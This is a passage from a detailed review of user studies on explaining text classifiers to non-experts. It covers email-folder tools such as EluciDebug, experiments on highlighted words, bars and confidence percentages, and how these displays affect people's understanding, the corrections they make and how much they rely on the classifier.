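| Deciding how to go about fixing the program (design) | "Can we just click File It?" | 46 | 14.3% |
| Deciding which way or how far to move a bar (use) | "So is [this word] 'unimportant'?" | 41 | 12.7% |
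| Making sense of a surprising response (understanding) | "Why is 'web' more forbidden for [the] Systems [folder]?" | 11 | 3.4% |

The 2011 article drops the decimals, giving 40% for selection, 28% for coordination and 3% for understanding. In the questionnaires, 16 of the 22 participants also mentioned having trouble working out which words were important.

Participants did a lot of searching. The activity logs show that they scrolled through the bars about 144 times per session and changed them about 37 times, combining the averages for women and men, while each pair filed about 16 messages. Difficulties were as common at the end of a session as at the beginning, so 40 minutes of practice did not make the task noticeably easier.

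One pair looking for a useful word considered *interview*, then *working*, *work*, *scheduling* and *scientist*. They rejected *working* because it "could be used for anything really", *scheduling* because it could belong in News, and *scientist* because it could be Personal. Their reasoning was sound, but they seem to have relied on their general sense of the words. The two-folder chart could have shown them how common each word was in the two folders they were comparing.

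Part of the difficulty came from the task, because participants were sorting strangers' mail after only a few minutes with the folders and had been told that there was no correct answer. People sorting their own mail might find useful words more easily. The chart also made the search harder because it had a bar for every word in the collection. The 2009 paper gives the number of words as about 16,000, while the 2011 article gives it as 6,000.

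The women's pairs averaged 14 difficulties with choosing words, compared with 9 for the men's pairs. Kulesza and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant but call for a larger experiment. The women's pairs also worked with more different words (106 compared with 62), so they had more occasions to hesitate over a choice. In the 2009 paper, the researchers did not run significance tests on what followed each difficulty because they had formed no hypotheses in advance. The difference in how often pairs had difficulty choosing words deserves similar caution, since there were only 11 pairs.

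About 42% of the requests the researchers recorded were for concrete advice about which words to change, by how much, and with what effect. After participants had trouble with the effects of a change, they asked about the program's current reasoning 74% of the time. The prototype's menu of questions and answers was supposed to explain this reasoning, but participants often complained that the written answers were the same for every message.

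### The popularity effect

Much of the trouble people had predicting the effects of a change came from what Kulesza and colleagues call the popularity effect, in which the classifier starts moving the rest of the inbox into the folder with the most filed messages. A few changes could wrongly move dozens of messages there. People who worked on one folder at a time, a reasonable way to tidy a mailbox, ran into the problem repeatedly as each folder in turn became the fullest.

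Kulesza and colleagues attribute this to the small and unequal amounts of training data. As Systems fills up, the classifier gets good estimates of how often words such as *Windows* and *McAfee* occur there, but its estimates for the smaller folders still depend on the exact wording of a few messages. A new message rarely matches that wording closely, so the smaller folders get low scores and the message goes to Systems by default. If the user then adjusts the bars for a small folder to suit one message, the folder may fit an even narrower range of messages.

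Absence evidence can strengthen the effect. Suppose that Systems has grown to 60 messages while Personal still has 20, and that the classifier uses the Bernoulli model with the smoothing described earlier. A word that occurs in neither folder has a probability of 1/62 in Systems and 1/22 in Personal. Its absence from a new message therefore favours Systems by

log [(61/62) / (21/22)] = 0.03

which is negligible for one word. But 1,000 such absences add up to about 30, while the larger prior of Systems adds only 1.10. Words that are present can pull the other way: one that is in the new message but in neither folder favours Personal by 1.04, so it would take 29 of them to cancel the 1,000 absences.

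No single bar would show this, because the two bars for each of the 1,000 words would be near the Forbidden end and only 3% of the scale apart, with the bar for Personal slightly higher. A user looking for the word that sent the message to Systems would not find one. The size of the effect depends on the smoothing, so this calculation shows how the effect can arise but not how large it was in the study.

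An earlier version of the complaint appeared in a 2008 experiment with 43 students, reported by Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*. The email program listed the top ten keywords for a message, let the students change them, and highlighted in red any message whose predicted folder had changed. In questionnaires afterwards, 12 students complained about changes that turned most of the inbox red, and one wrote, "A small change swung most of the inbox emails to a given folder." Another 16 said the program learned too little from them.

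That program combined naive Bayes with a second classifier based on the user's keywords, so the cause may have been somewhat different. The program was unstable with little training data. One participant's classifier filed many Systems messages correctly with 50 training examples, but got almost all of them wrong with one more.

### Whether the bars were easy to understand

Kulesza and colleagues conclude from the low count of understanding difficulties that the bar was a simple device "which participants had no trouble using or understanding". They attribute the problem to having to choose among so many bars. The counts support the second claim better than the first.

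The table includes 41 cases, nearly four per session, in which people did not know which way or how far to move a bar. Participants therefore had some trouble using the bars, though they usually got past it without help.

The count of understanding difficulties is also narrow. In the 2011 article, people had an understanding difficulty when they thought they knew what to do but the result surprised them. One participant made *resume* Required for a folder, saw no change and asked, "Why didn't it change it?" That seems to fit the definition, but the researchers coded it as a difficulty with coordinating changes. They allowed only one code for each turn in the conversation, so a remark could not count as both. If every coordination difficulty also involved a failure to understand, the share for understanding would rise from 3% to 32%. The true figure could be anywhere in that range, and misreadings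 that people didn't voice would add to it.

The bars make it hard to see the answer to the question about *resume*. Suppose the word's probability in Resumes was 0.3 and the participant raised it to 0.99. For a message that contains *resume*, the score for Resumes rises by log(0.99/0.3), or 1.19. If another folder was ahead by more than that, the classifier still picks that folder. Lowering the word's bar for the leading folder from 0.3 to 0.01 would have had much more effect, reducing that folder's score by 3.40.

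Raising the bar for *resume* also lowers the Resumes folder's score for every message without the word. The probability that a Resumes message lacks the word falls from 0.7 to 0.01, which reduces the score for those messages by 4.25. One drag can therefore fail to move the message on the screen and push several others out of the folder. A participant could know how to slide the bar and still not understand why this happened.

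The *please* example, which Kulesza and colleagues made up to introduce the prototype, has a similar problem. The word's bars are equal for Resumes and Systems, so it did not contribute to the misfiling. But the user thinks *please* is rare in Systems messages, so she lowers its bar for that folder. The correction may improve the classifier in the long run.

Lowering the bar could, however, make the mistake harder to fix for the message on the screen. Suppose both bars stood at 0.4 and the user lowered the one for Systems to 0.1. If the message contains *please*, the score for Systems falls by 1.39, which moves the message further from the folder she wants. If the message doesn't contain the word, the score rises by 0.41. In the scenario, the message stays in Resumes.

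The study did not report a comprehension test that could settle the matter, such as showing people a chart and asking which words separated the two folders, or whether the message would move if a given word were missing. The 2007 study tested comprehension, but it used printed lists of keywords instead of bars and did not ask people to identify the word a decision depended on.

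## Controlled experiments with naive Bayes explanations

To find out whether displays help, the Oregon State group ran two experiments comparing people who were given a display with people who were not. The first, in 2010, used a program called AutoCoder, and the second, in 2015, used EluciDebug. In both, people corrected a naive Bayes classifier as they worked, and the researchers measured how much it improved. The second experiment also tested what people understood, which the study of sliding bars had not done.

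### Confidence pies in AutoCoder

AutoCoder helps researchers label segments of a transcript, using the four labels from the study of nine students. Once the user has labelled three segments, the program predicts labels for the rest with a variant of naive Bayes that also considers neighbouring segments. The user can correct a label or highlight the words and punctuation that justify it. The program treats the highlighted text as strong evidence for that label.

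Kulesza and colleagues compared four versions of the program. All four, including the control version, listed the most influential words for each prediction, let users suggest words, and put a dot beside any prediction that had just changed.

| Version | Displays added | Effect of users' word suggestions on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | No significant change |
| Logic | Reasons based on absent words; a count of the segments each reason could affect | No significant change |
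| Outputs | A pie chart of confidence for each prediction; bars comparing the share of each label in the user's work and in the program's predictions | Mean gain of 18% |
| Both | All four | No significant change |

None of the 74 participants had any experience with machine learning. After a 30-minute tutorial, each person used two of the versions on two transcripts, for about half an hour each. So about 37 people used each version.

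For each participant, the researchers compared a classifier trained only on the person's label changes with one that also used the person's word suggestions. Among people who had the pies and bars, the suggestions raised the F1 score by 18% on average, but individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. The 18% is therefore not a comparison between versions. With 37 people, the largest gain would account for 5.5 of the 18 percentage points. The significance test used ranks, so the largest gain does not explain the finding, but the average is a poor guide to what a typical user would gain.

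It is also unclear whether the pies and bars caused the gain. The version with all four displays included them too, but its users' suggestions did not help significantly. Kulesza and colleagues think so many displays may have confused people. They report no direct test of whether the gain differed between versions, and a significant result in one group but not in the others does not establish a difference between them. The experiment also can't show whether listing influential words helps, because the control version already did so, and it can't separate the effect of the pies from that of the bars.

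More participants rated the pies helpful than chance would predict. Participants were divided on the label bars, and a statistically significant number found the two logic displays unhelpful. One said of the segment counts, "The number in the circle means nothing to me." Participants who used the version with only the logic displays also reported more frustration and effort. Yet more people preferred the version with all four displays to the one with only pies and bars, even though their suggestions had helped the classifier only in the version with pies and bars alone. People's preferences are therefore a weak guide to which display helps them improve a classifier.

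The pie charts were meant to draw attention to uncertain predictions so that people would check them, but some participants used the charts to make their own decisions. One said, "If I was undecided, the pie would help me decide," and another felt obliged to agree with the program.

That is a problem because the user's labels are also the classifier's training data. In the hockey example, suppose a message consists of five different words that occur in none of the 100 training messages. The classifier skips all five, so the prior alone gives Hockey 60%. An undecided user who follows that figure files the message in Hockey. Each of the five words has now occurred once in hockey messages and never in baseball messages, so each multiplies the odds for Hockey by about 1.6. For a second message with the same five words, the display would show 94%. The only new evidence behind that 34-point rise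 is the user's decision to follow the display.

The label bars, which Kulesza and colleagues added to warn people about the popularity effect, had a similar side effect. One participant reported "an internal drive to want to teach the computer to be equal" and thought this had led them to favour some labels over others. But a transcript may not contain equal numbers of each label, so evening them out can make the training data less accurate.

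### The EluciDebug test of understanding

For the EluciDebug experiment, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people from the university and the local community who had at most introductory programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug with its word cloud, folder-size chart, word bars and confidence column. The other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could improve the classifier only by filing messages.

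Both groups began with five filed messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unfiled ones. A researcher showed them how to operate the program but not how it made predictions. They then had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible.

Afterwards, participants received three short messages about swimming and tennis and were told that a classifier had learned from these alone. For each of 12 new messages, they said which topic the classifier would choose and why. The researchers had written the new messages so that a single factor determined each answer: an obvious word, such as the name of the sport; a subtle word, which has no natural link to the topic but happened to appear in its training messages; or the number of training messages about each topic.

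A grader scored only the participants' reasons, because participants could guess the topic. The grader did not know which group each participant was in. A correct reason earned two points, and a partly correct reason earned one. The figures in brackets are standard deviations.

| What determined the prediction | Maximum | Without explanations | With explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 6.7 (2.7) | 7.3 (1.8) | 0.345 |
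| Subtle words | 8 | 2.8 (2.6) | 6.8 (1.9) | below 0.001 |
| Category sizes | 8 | 0.6 (1.5) | 1.8 (3.0) | 0.099 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 (5.3) | 15.8 (4.6) | below 0.001 |

The group with explanations had a 52% higher total, and most of the difference came from the subtle words. (The three scores for the group without explanations add up to 10.1, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) Without explanations, people noticed words that made sense to them and missed most of the others. Participants in the 2007 study had also judged keywords by their meaning.

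But the groups took slightly different tests. Participants who had used the explanations also received a chart of the words in the swimming and tennis classifier, like the one in EluciDebug. They could look up a subtle word and see which topic had the taller bar. The other participants had to realise that such a word could affect the classification, then find it in the training messages.

The score of 6.8 out of 8 therefore shows that people could use a word chart in front of them, which matters because an email program could always show one. The score is weaker evidence that they had formed a better mental model during the 30 minutes. Giving the chart to only half of each group would have separated the two effects.

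The two groups had also practiced differently. People with the full version could add and remove words, drag the bars and watch the predictions change, so some of what they learned may have come from experimenting. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey, cites a 2019 study in which interactive explanations improved comprehension more than static ones but took longer. The 52% gain reflects the combined effect of the explanations, the editing tools and having a chart during the test, so it can't be credited to the display alone.

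The test also did not cover the mistakes that importance charts are most likely to cause. One factor determined each answer, so participants never had to weigh a strong word against several weaker ones or work out whether the prediction would change without its strongest word. A participant with a perfect score could still have misread the chart for "stanley cup game", where removing the word with the tallest bar would not change the prediction.

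### The missing prior

Most participants in both groups gave no correct reason for any of the category-size questions. The group with explanations averaged only 1.8 out of 8, even though they had a chart of folder sizes on the screen throughout the task, under a text explaining that both words and folder size affect each prediction. The large standard deviation suggests that a few people did understand the effect of folder size.

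Kulesza and colleagues conclude that the folder-size chart either failed to explain the prior or failed to attract attention. The task may also have given people little reason to notice it. The folders began with five messages each, so the prior initially favoured neither sport. If a participant finished with 30 hockey messages and 27 baseball messages, the prior would have a weight of only 0.11, half that of *game* in the hockey example. In the test, three messages about two topics had to be divided two to one, which gives a weight of 0.69. The prior alone would assign a new message containing none of the learned words to the larger topic. The word chart supplied for the test did not show this effect.

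People with far more training also have trouble with priors. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners with one to 20 years of experience. The participants thought aloud while using a chart of weights of evidence to answer questions about a classifier's predictions. The study had no end users and no comparison group.

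The classifier sorted news articles into six categories using information such as their length, links and emotional tone. It was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the study tests how evidence is displayed rather than naive Bayes itself. The chart had blue bars for evidence for a category and red bars for evidence against it. A separate panel showed the prior log-odds, the total weight of evidence and their sum, the posterior log-odds.

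Seven of the ten participants struggled to understand and use the prior, although they spent an average of a third of the roughly 40-minute tutorial on it. Most ended up ignoring the prior or using it incorrectly. This is the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge a probability from the evidence in one case and neglect how common the outcome is. Even so, participants correctly answered main-task questions for which the prior was relevant. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that people may have used the displayed probabilities without understanding the concept behind them.

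Some participants also confused negative weights of evidence with negative values of the feature, and two gave wrong answers as a result. A word count cannot be negative, so this exact mistake could not occur with an email classifier. But a reader could take a negative bar for *pitch* to mean that the message lacks the word, when it means that the word is present and favours Baseball. The keyword lists in the 2007 study caused similar confusion about evidence against the chosen folder.

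The practitioners had less difficulty with charts that compared more than two categories in steps. Suppose an email program has folders for Hockey, Baseball, Work and Family. The first chart would show why the classifier chose the two sports folders over the other two, and the second why it chose Hockey over Baseball. Each chart compares only two groups, so its weights still add up. Seven of the ten practitioners used such charts to explain accurately why the classifier had ruled out particular categories. One described the sequence as a story of how the classifier had reached its prediction.

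Because the participants were practitioners, it is hard to predict how end users would manage. Even the practitioners were learning about weight of evidence, having rated their familiarity with it before the study at only 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 7. Those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give more accurate answers, but it would be unrealistic to expect users of an email program to study log-odds for 40 minutes.

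### Better classifiers and the labour behind them

In the EluciDebug experiment, people who saw explanations trained better classifiers when the classifiers used a limited selection of words, with an average F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for people without explanations. When the classifiers used every word in the messages participants had filed, people without explanations did better, averaging 0.94 compared with 0.87.

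In the first comparison, only the group without explanations used ten-word classifiers throughout, although the comparison is often described as if both groups did. The program chose that group's ten most informative words again after each message they filed. People with explanations started with ten words and then changed the list themselves. On average, they removed 8.2 words and added 34.5, which left about 36, and they adjusted the importance of a word 18.3 times.

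The longer list probably doesn't explain the higher score, since the earlier test found no improvement between 10 and 50 automatically selected words. Participants' knowledge of the two sports is a more likely explanation. The program chose its first ten words from only ten messages, so some of those words would have been common in one folder by chance. Participants removed 7.4 of the ten on average.

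In the second comparison, the classifiers learned only from the filed messages, not from changes to words and bars. People without explanations had filed 182 messages on average, compared with 47 for people with explanations. The extra labels produced a better classifier once it could use every word.

Each time participants with explanations filed a message or changed a word, their classifier's F1 score rose by an average of 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for participants without explanations. When Kulesza and colleagues compared classifiers after equal numbers of actions, the group without explanations was never ahead.

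The benefit of editing words therefore depends on how many messages a person is willing to file. Someone with a new folder and ten messages can improve the classifier quickly by naming a few useful words, but someone who would file 180 messages may do better with no explanation and a classifier that uses every word. The editing tools also seem to have led people to file fewer messages. Three people who had the tools filed none, whereas everyone in the other group filed at least 56.

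People who scored higher on the test of understanding also tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and was calculated across both groups. The group with explanations scored higher on both measures, so the correlation could appear even if understanding made no difference to anyone's classifier. Separate correlations for each group would have been more informative.

Participants who saw explanations rated their program slightly more helpful than those who did not (4.8 versus 4.3 on a six-point scale), and did not report a heavier workload. Several people in the group without explanations asked for them. One called the program annoying and said it "would have been easier if we knew how it made predictions".

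*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, reports that EluciDebug helped users understand the system's logic and adapt it to their needs more quickly. That is a fair summary of the program as a whole, but this experiment gives no reason to expect the same results from adding a word cloud and a column of percentages to an ordinary mail program if users can't edit the words.

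### Explanations without the power to edit

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two later experiments that separated the two parts of the EluciDebug package. Both used the same kind of classifier and messages from the same hockey and baseball newsgroups. Each experiment had 180 participants, recruited online, who imagined they were deciding whether to use the classifier to sort their boss's email.

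Half of the participants saw explanations, in the form of three highlighted words in each message, and half saw none. Within each half, a third could only read the predictions, a third could confirm or correct them, and a third could name three words that the classifier should use. All six groups reviewed 20 messages. In the first experiment, the classifier had learned from 16 messages and was 76.5% accurate. In the second, it had learned from 200 and was 94.4% accurate. The classifier did not change while people used it, so their reactions could not depend on how well it responded to their corrections.

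With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated, less trusting and less willing to use the program. Being able to give feedback had the opposite effect on all three, and people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback had the most negative experience. Everyone saw the same 20 predictions, five of them wrong, so the highlighted words must have caused the loss of trust. Less trust may be appropriate for a program that misfiles about a quarter of the mail.

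The choice of words may also have made the classifier look worse than it was. Smith-Renner and colleagues highlighted the words with the largest difference between their two probabilities:

|P(w|baseball) − P(w|hockey)|

EluciDebug highlights words by the gap between their two bars, which favours common words such as *game* over stronger evidence such as *stanley*. Because the formula ignores which bar is larger, it can also highlight a word that counts against the predicted folder. One participant complained that the program often did not highlight the best words. This may be partly due to the formula, since a chart of log-ratios for the same classifier could have shown different words.

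With the stronger classifier, explanations no longer increased frustration, and people who saw them rated their own understanding higher. Many said they could see the program's reasoning and agreed with it. These were opinions; unlike the EluciDebug test, the experiment did not grade people's reasons. Trust depended on the combination of explanation and feedback. When the program asked people for useful words without showing them any, they trusted it less than people who had neither explanations nor a way to give feedback.

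After the first experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback to the weaker classifier. Corrected and confirmed labels raised its accuracy to 83.6%, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. Showing participants explanations changed the resulting accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

This supports the suspicion that EluciDebug's users built better classifiers because they could edit the words, not because they could see the explanations. The comparison is not exact, because EluciDebug showed every word the classifier used, with bars for both folders, and updated its predictions after each edit. The later experiments showed only three words per message and no response to feedback, so people had less chance to learn.

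The highlighted words somewhat influenced which words people suggested. For people who saw them, 28% of suggestions were among the classifier's top three words for the message, compared with 21% for people who did not. Most people in both groups preferred their own words.

Explanations also did little to correct a misunderstanding about when the classifier learns. Near the end of the first experiment, participants saw a message the classifier had earlier misclassified and predicted how it would label the message this time. Among the 60 who had given no feedback, 53% thought it would now be right, although nothing had happened to change its answer. The figure was 43% for those who had seen explanations and 63% for those who had not, a difference of about six people.

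When asked why they expected the classifier to improve or not, 28% of those 60 people said it would learn from its mistakes, and only 13% recognised that it had nothing to learn from. Smith-Renner and colleagues had predicted that explanations would make people expect more improvement, because people who can explain their errors usually learn from them. They found no such effect in either experiment.

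### Judging a filter by its words

A user may look at the words a filter uses before deciding whether to let it handle any mail. Pazzani (2000), in *Representation of Electronic Mail Filtering Profiles*, tested whether the form of a filter affects that decision. The 133 participants were information and computer science students, so they probably knew more about programs than most email users.

The students played the role of a faculty member's assistant. They first decided whether to forward or discard each of 40 real messages, and learned after each one whether they had chosen correctly. They then looked at nine descriptions of filters and rated how willing they would be to use each one for the same job, from −3 to +3.

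The filters came in three forms. One was a list of rules, such as discarding any message that contained both *free* and *call*. Another was an equation that added up word weights, which were positive for words that favoured discarding a message and negative for words that favoured forwarding it. The third, which Pazzani called a prototype, was a pair of short word lists. It discarded a message that had more words in common with the first list than with the second. Each form had one version that used single words, one that could also use pairs of words, and one trained on data in which a fifth of the labels were wrong.

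| Form of filter | Single words | With word pairs | With word pairs and wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.015 | −0.135 | −0.105 |
| Weighted sum | 0.421 | 0.518 | −0.120 |
| Two word lists | 0.677 | 1.06 | 0.195 |

The two word lists with pairs were the most popular, and significantly more popular than the corresponding rules and weighted sum, but their average rating was only about 1 on a scale that went up to 3.

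Rules were the easiest explanation to understand in the 2007 study but the least acceptable kind of filter in this one. Pazzani's account reconciles the two results. People can see exactly how a rule works, so they can easily think of a message it would get wrong. For example, a rule that discards any message containing *XXX* as pornography would also discard mail about Super Bowl XXX.

Nobody told the students which filters had learned from faulty data, but they rated the faulty weighted sum and the faulty word lists lower than the sound versions. They did not distinguish sound rules from faulty ones. As in the experiments with highlighted words, people could sometimes tell from the words a classifier used that it was poor. Pazzani thinks the students noticed that the faulty filters used different words, and doubts that they could have detected small errors in the weights.

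None of the nine filters used naive Bayes. The weighted sum is the closest, since naive Bayes also adds up a weight for each word. But Pazzani's weights came from a perceptron, which adjusts all the weights together until their sum sorts the training messages well. As a result, *com* counted slightly in favour of forwarding a message, although it was much more common in unwanted mail. Pazzani had found earlier that people prefer weights whose signs match the direction of the correlation. A naive Bayes chart would satisfy that preference, because the classifier estimates each word's weight separately.

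The presentation also put the weighted sum at a disadvantage. Students saw an equation with about 30 terms, and Pazzani notes that colour and brightness might have shown the signs and sizes of the weights better. The low ratings are therefore stronger evidence against printing weights as an equation than against drawing them as bars.

Explanations can also be judged by whether they help people make better choices. In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) tested this with a book recommender that used a naive Bayes classifier on book descriptions. Its keyword explanation listed words from a book's description with strengths calculated from the classifier's word probabilities. Participants rated a book after seeing only the explanation, then rated it again after reading about the book itself. If the explanation had informed them well, the two ratings would be close.

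Keywords did better on this measure than a chart of similar readers' ratings, and the chart led people to overestimate how much they would like the book. Readers can compare words such as *murder* and *detective* with their own taste, whereas a chart full of high ratings mostly encourages them to agree. The test did not require anyone to understand how the classifier combined the words, so a keyword list may help someone choose a book without accurately showing why the program recommended it.

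## Controlled experiments with word weights and confidence in other text classifiers

Many of the larger experiments on word-importance displays used classifiers other than naive Bayes. Their results are still relevant to naive Bayes because several used logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, which also add up word weights. Highlighted words, bars and percentages also look much the same to a reader whichever method produced them.

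The comparison with naive Bayes is weaker in some respects. Displays for the other linear methods double-count overlapping evidence less often than a naive Bayes chart does. Researchers who showed people a percentage usually checked or corrected its calibration first, so their figures were probably more accurate than those of an uncorrected naive Bayes classifier. Some experiments used neural networks, whose highlights only approximate the model's calculation. The participants were mostly paid online workers judging strangers' hotel reviews or biographies, while people sorting their own email often know the right folder.

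Word highlighting is still the usual baseline. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared this baseline with short narratives written by a language model, in an experiment where 166 online shoppers used a fake-review classifier.

### Four outcomes that studies often merge

A display might help people predict the classifier's output, name the words that mattered, or rely on the classifier only when it is right. It might also change how much trust they report. Suppose the colleague named Stanley sends the message "stanley cup game" about the local baseball league. One user correctly predicts that the classifier will choose Hockey, another can say that *stanley* had the largest weight, a third moves the message to Baseball, and a fourth reports high trust in the program. A user who does one of these things may not be able or willing to do the others.

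The experiments suggest the following pattern.

| Display | Predicting the output | Naming the words that mattered | Relying only on correct labels | Reported trust or approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | No gain after the highlights were gone | Mostly accurate, with some distortion | No consistent gain | Depended on which words were highlighted |
| Bars | Not tested | Removed the distortion from word length but not most others | No effect in a very small test | Not tested |
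| List of the model's strongest words | No gain, but better at changing the output | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Confidence percentage | Not tested | Not tested | Reliance followed confidence; overstated confidence increased over-reliance | No significant change when the percentage was wrong |

Reliance is the easiest of these outcomes to mismeasure. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, distinguish four cases, since people can accept or overrule a label that is right or wrong. Accepting wrong labels is over-reliance, and overruling right ones is under-reliance. With two categories, the accuracy of people's final answers is

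accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the classifier's accuracy, r is the share of its right labels that people accept, and w is the share of its wrong labels that they accept.

If a display raises the share of labels people accept by 10 percentage points, for right and wrong labels alike, their accuracy changes by 10 × (2a − 1) points, where a is the classifier's accuracy. With a classifier that is right 87% of the time, they gain 7.4 points without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. With one that is right 57% of the time, they gain only 1.4. Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments comes from this difference in classifier accuracy.

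### Reading the importance of a word

People can misread even a display that shows each word's importance directly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews. Each word had a red background, and participants understood that a deeper red meant more influence on a program that judged whether the review was positive or negative. They rated how important one word in each sentence was to the program, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were in fact random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the shade from the effects of the words themselves.

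The shade had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so people mostly read the display as intended. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. They were higher in short sentences and towards the end of the session. A word with a strongly positive or negative meaning got a higher rating than its shade justified, and a word got a lower rating if other words in the sentence had darker shades.

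Schuff and colleagues think word length mattered because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They think meaning had an effect because people answered an easier question, how important a word would be to *them*, instead of how important it was to the program. One participant was "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important" and rated it 3, despite its red background.

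The distortions varied between experiments. In a second study, 25 German speakers rated words for a program that supposedly checked facts. Word length, sentence length and sentence order again affected the ratings, and so did capital letters, a word's position and its grammatical role, but the effect of darker neighbours did not recur. A third study, with 60 people and 9,000 ratings, used shades from a real classifier. Apart from the shade itself, only word length affected ratings in all three studies.

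*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the test with Wikipedia sentences, using both random shades and Shapley values. It reproduced the effects of word length, sentence order, capital letters and grammatical role, and also found that neighbouring words affect how people interpret a highlight.

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies in their third study. The first replaced the coloured backgrounds with bars of equal width, drawn apart from the text on a scale from 0 to 1. The bars removed the effect of word length but not most of the other distortions. The researchers had expected the fixed scale to stop people from judging words relative to one another, but it didn't. The second remedy adjusted the shades to cancel the predicted errors. It removed the drift in ratings over the session but introduced a new distortion from word length.

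This is a reason to prefer bars to word clouds for naive Bayes, though the experiments did not include a word cloud. At the same type size, *canadian* takes up more than twice as much space as *cup*. If people respond to area, *canadian* will seem more important even when the classifier gives the two words equal weight. The advantage of bars may also depend on the scale. Because a weight of evidence has no upper limit, a designer has to choose where the scale ends and use the same scale for every message so that people can compare them.

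The ratings measured how strong a signal people thought each word was. Participants did not have to say whether the prediction would have changed without the word. A person could correctly rate *stanley* above *cup* and *game* and still wrongly believe that the Hockey prediction depended on *stanley*.

### Predicting the output and changing it

One experiment came closer to testing that belief by having people change words in hotel reviews. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) recruited 173 online workers and used two classifiers that separated genuine reviews from fake ones. The classifiers were a logistic regression model with 87.8% accuracy and BERT with 89.8%.

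Participants first guessed which label the classifier would give a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident in its label, without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but could not add a made-up complaint about rude staff. The classifier's confidence changed on the screen as they edited. Each person worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. Some groups saw explanations, but only during practice.

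For BERT, some groups saw highlights from LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered versions of one text. Others saw integrated gradients, which add up how the output responds to each word as the input moves from a neutral starting point to the actual text. The remaining groups saw word weights from a linear model trained to reproduce BERT's predictions, alone or with a list of the 20 strongest words for each label.

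| Classifier and explanation during practice | Labels guessed correctly | Fall in confidence, practice (points) | Fall in confidence, test (points) | Labels reversed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, word weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
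| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, weights from linear imitation | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, the same weights and word list | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, which were only slightly better than chance. Seeing the logistic regression weights while editing did help people edit. Those who saw the weights reversed 36.7% of the labels, compared with 8.2% for those who did not.

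Most of that advantage disappeared when the highlights were removed. In the test, people who had practised with the weights lowered the classifier's confidence by 3 points more than the others. Arora and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but their 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0, and they mark the difference in their table as significant only at the 10% level.

The result for guessing seems to conflict with the EluciDebug experiment, but EluciDebug's users could consult a word chart during the test. Arora's participants always guessed before seeing any explanation of the review, so they had to remember word weights from earlier reviews and estimate the total. Some of the cues were also unintuitive, such as *my* and *family* counting towards fake. The two experiments suggest that people can look up a word's effect but have trouble learning a whole model from highlighted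 examples.

The list of strongest words was the most useful addition. People who had seen it reversed nearly a third of BERT's labels in the test, about two and a half times as many as people who had seen no explanation. A naive Bayes program could take such a list directly from its own probabilities, without an imitation model. This supports showing users the whole model as well as the words in one message, as EluciDebug does. However, the list did not help people predict the labels. Knowing some words that push towards *fake* is enough to choose an edit, but predicting the label also requires weighing those words against the rest of the review.

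People also tended to edit highlighted words. If they had chosen words at random, about 20% of their edits would have fallen on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. With the logistic regression weights, about 40% of deletions did. With LIME's highlights, 49% of word substitutions did, even though editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation.

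### Accepting right and wrong labels

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing participants the answer first and the explanation at a later stage. Their accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants became more confident over the stages, but the explanations did not make them more accurate. The sample was small, about 27 people, judging from the test statistics.

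An earlier experiment had seemed more encouraging. Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) used the same collection of genuine and fake hotel reviews as Arora and colleagues' later study. The classifier was a linear support vector machine with 87% accuracy. Each version of the display was tested with 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for correct answers.

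| Help shown with the review | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and ten shaded words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Shaded words helped only slightly when shown without the classifier's label. With the label, they raised accuracy by 10.6 points, almost as much as the statement about the classifier's accuracy did. But every group was less accurate than the classifier alone, so people could have done better by accepting more of its labels.

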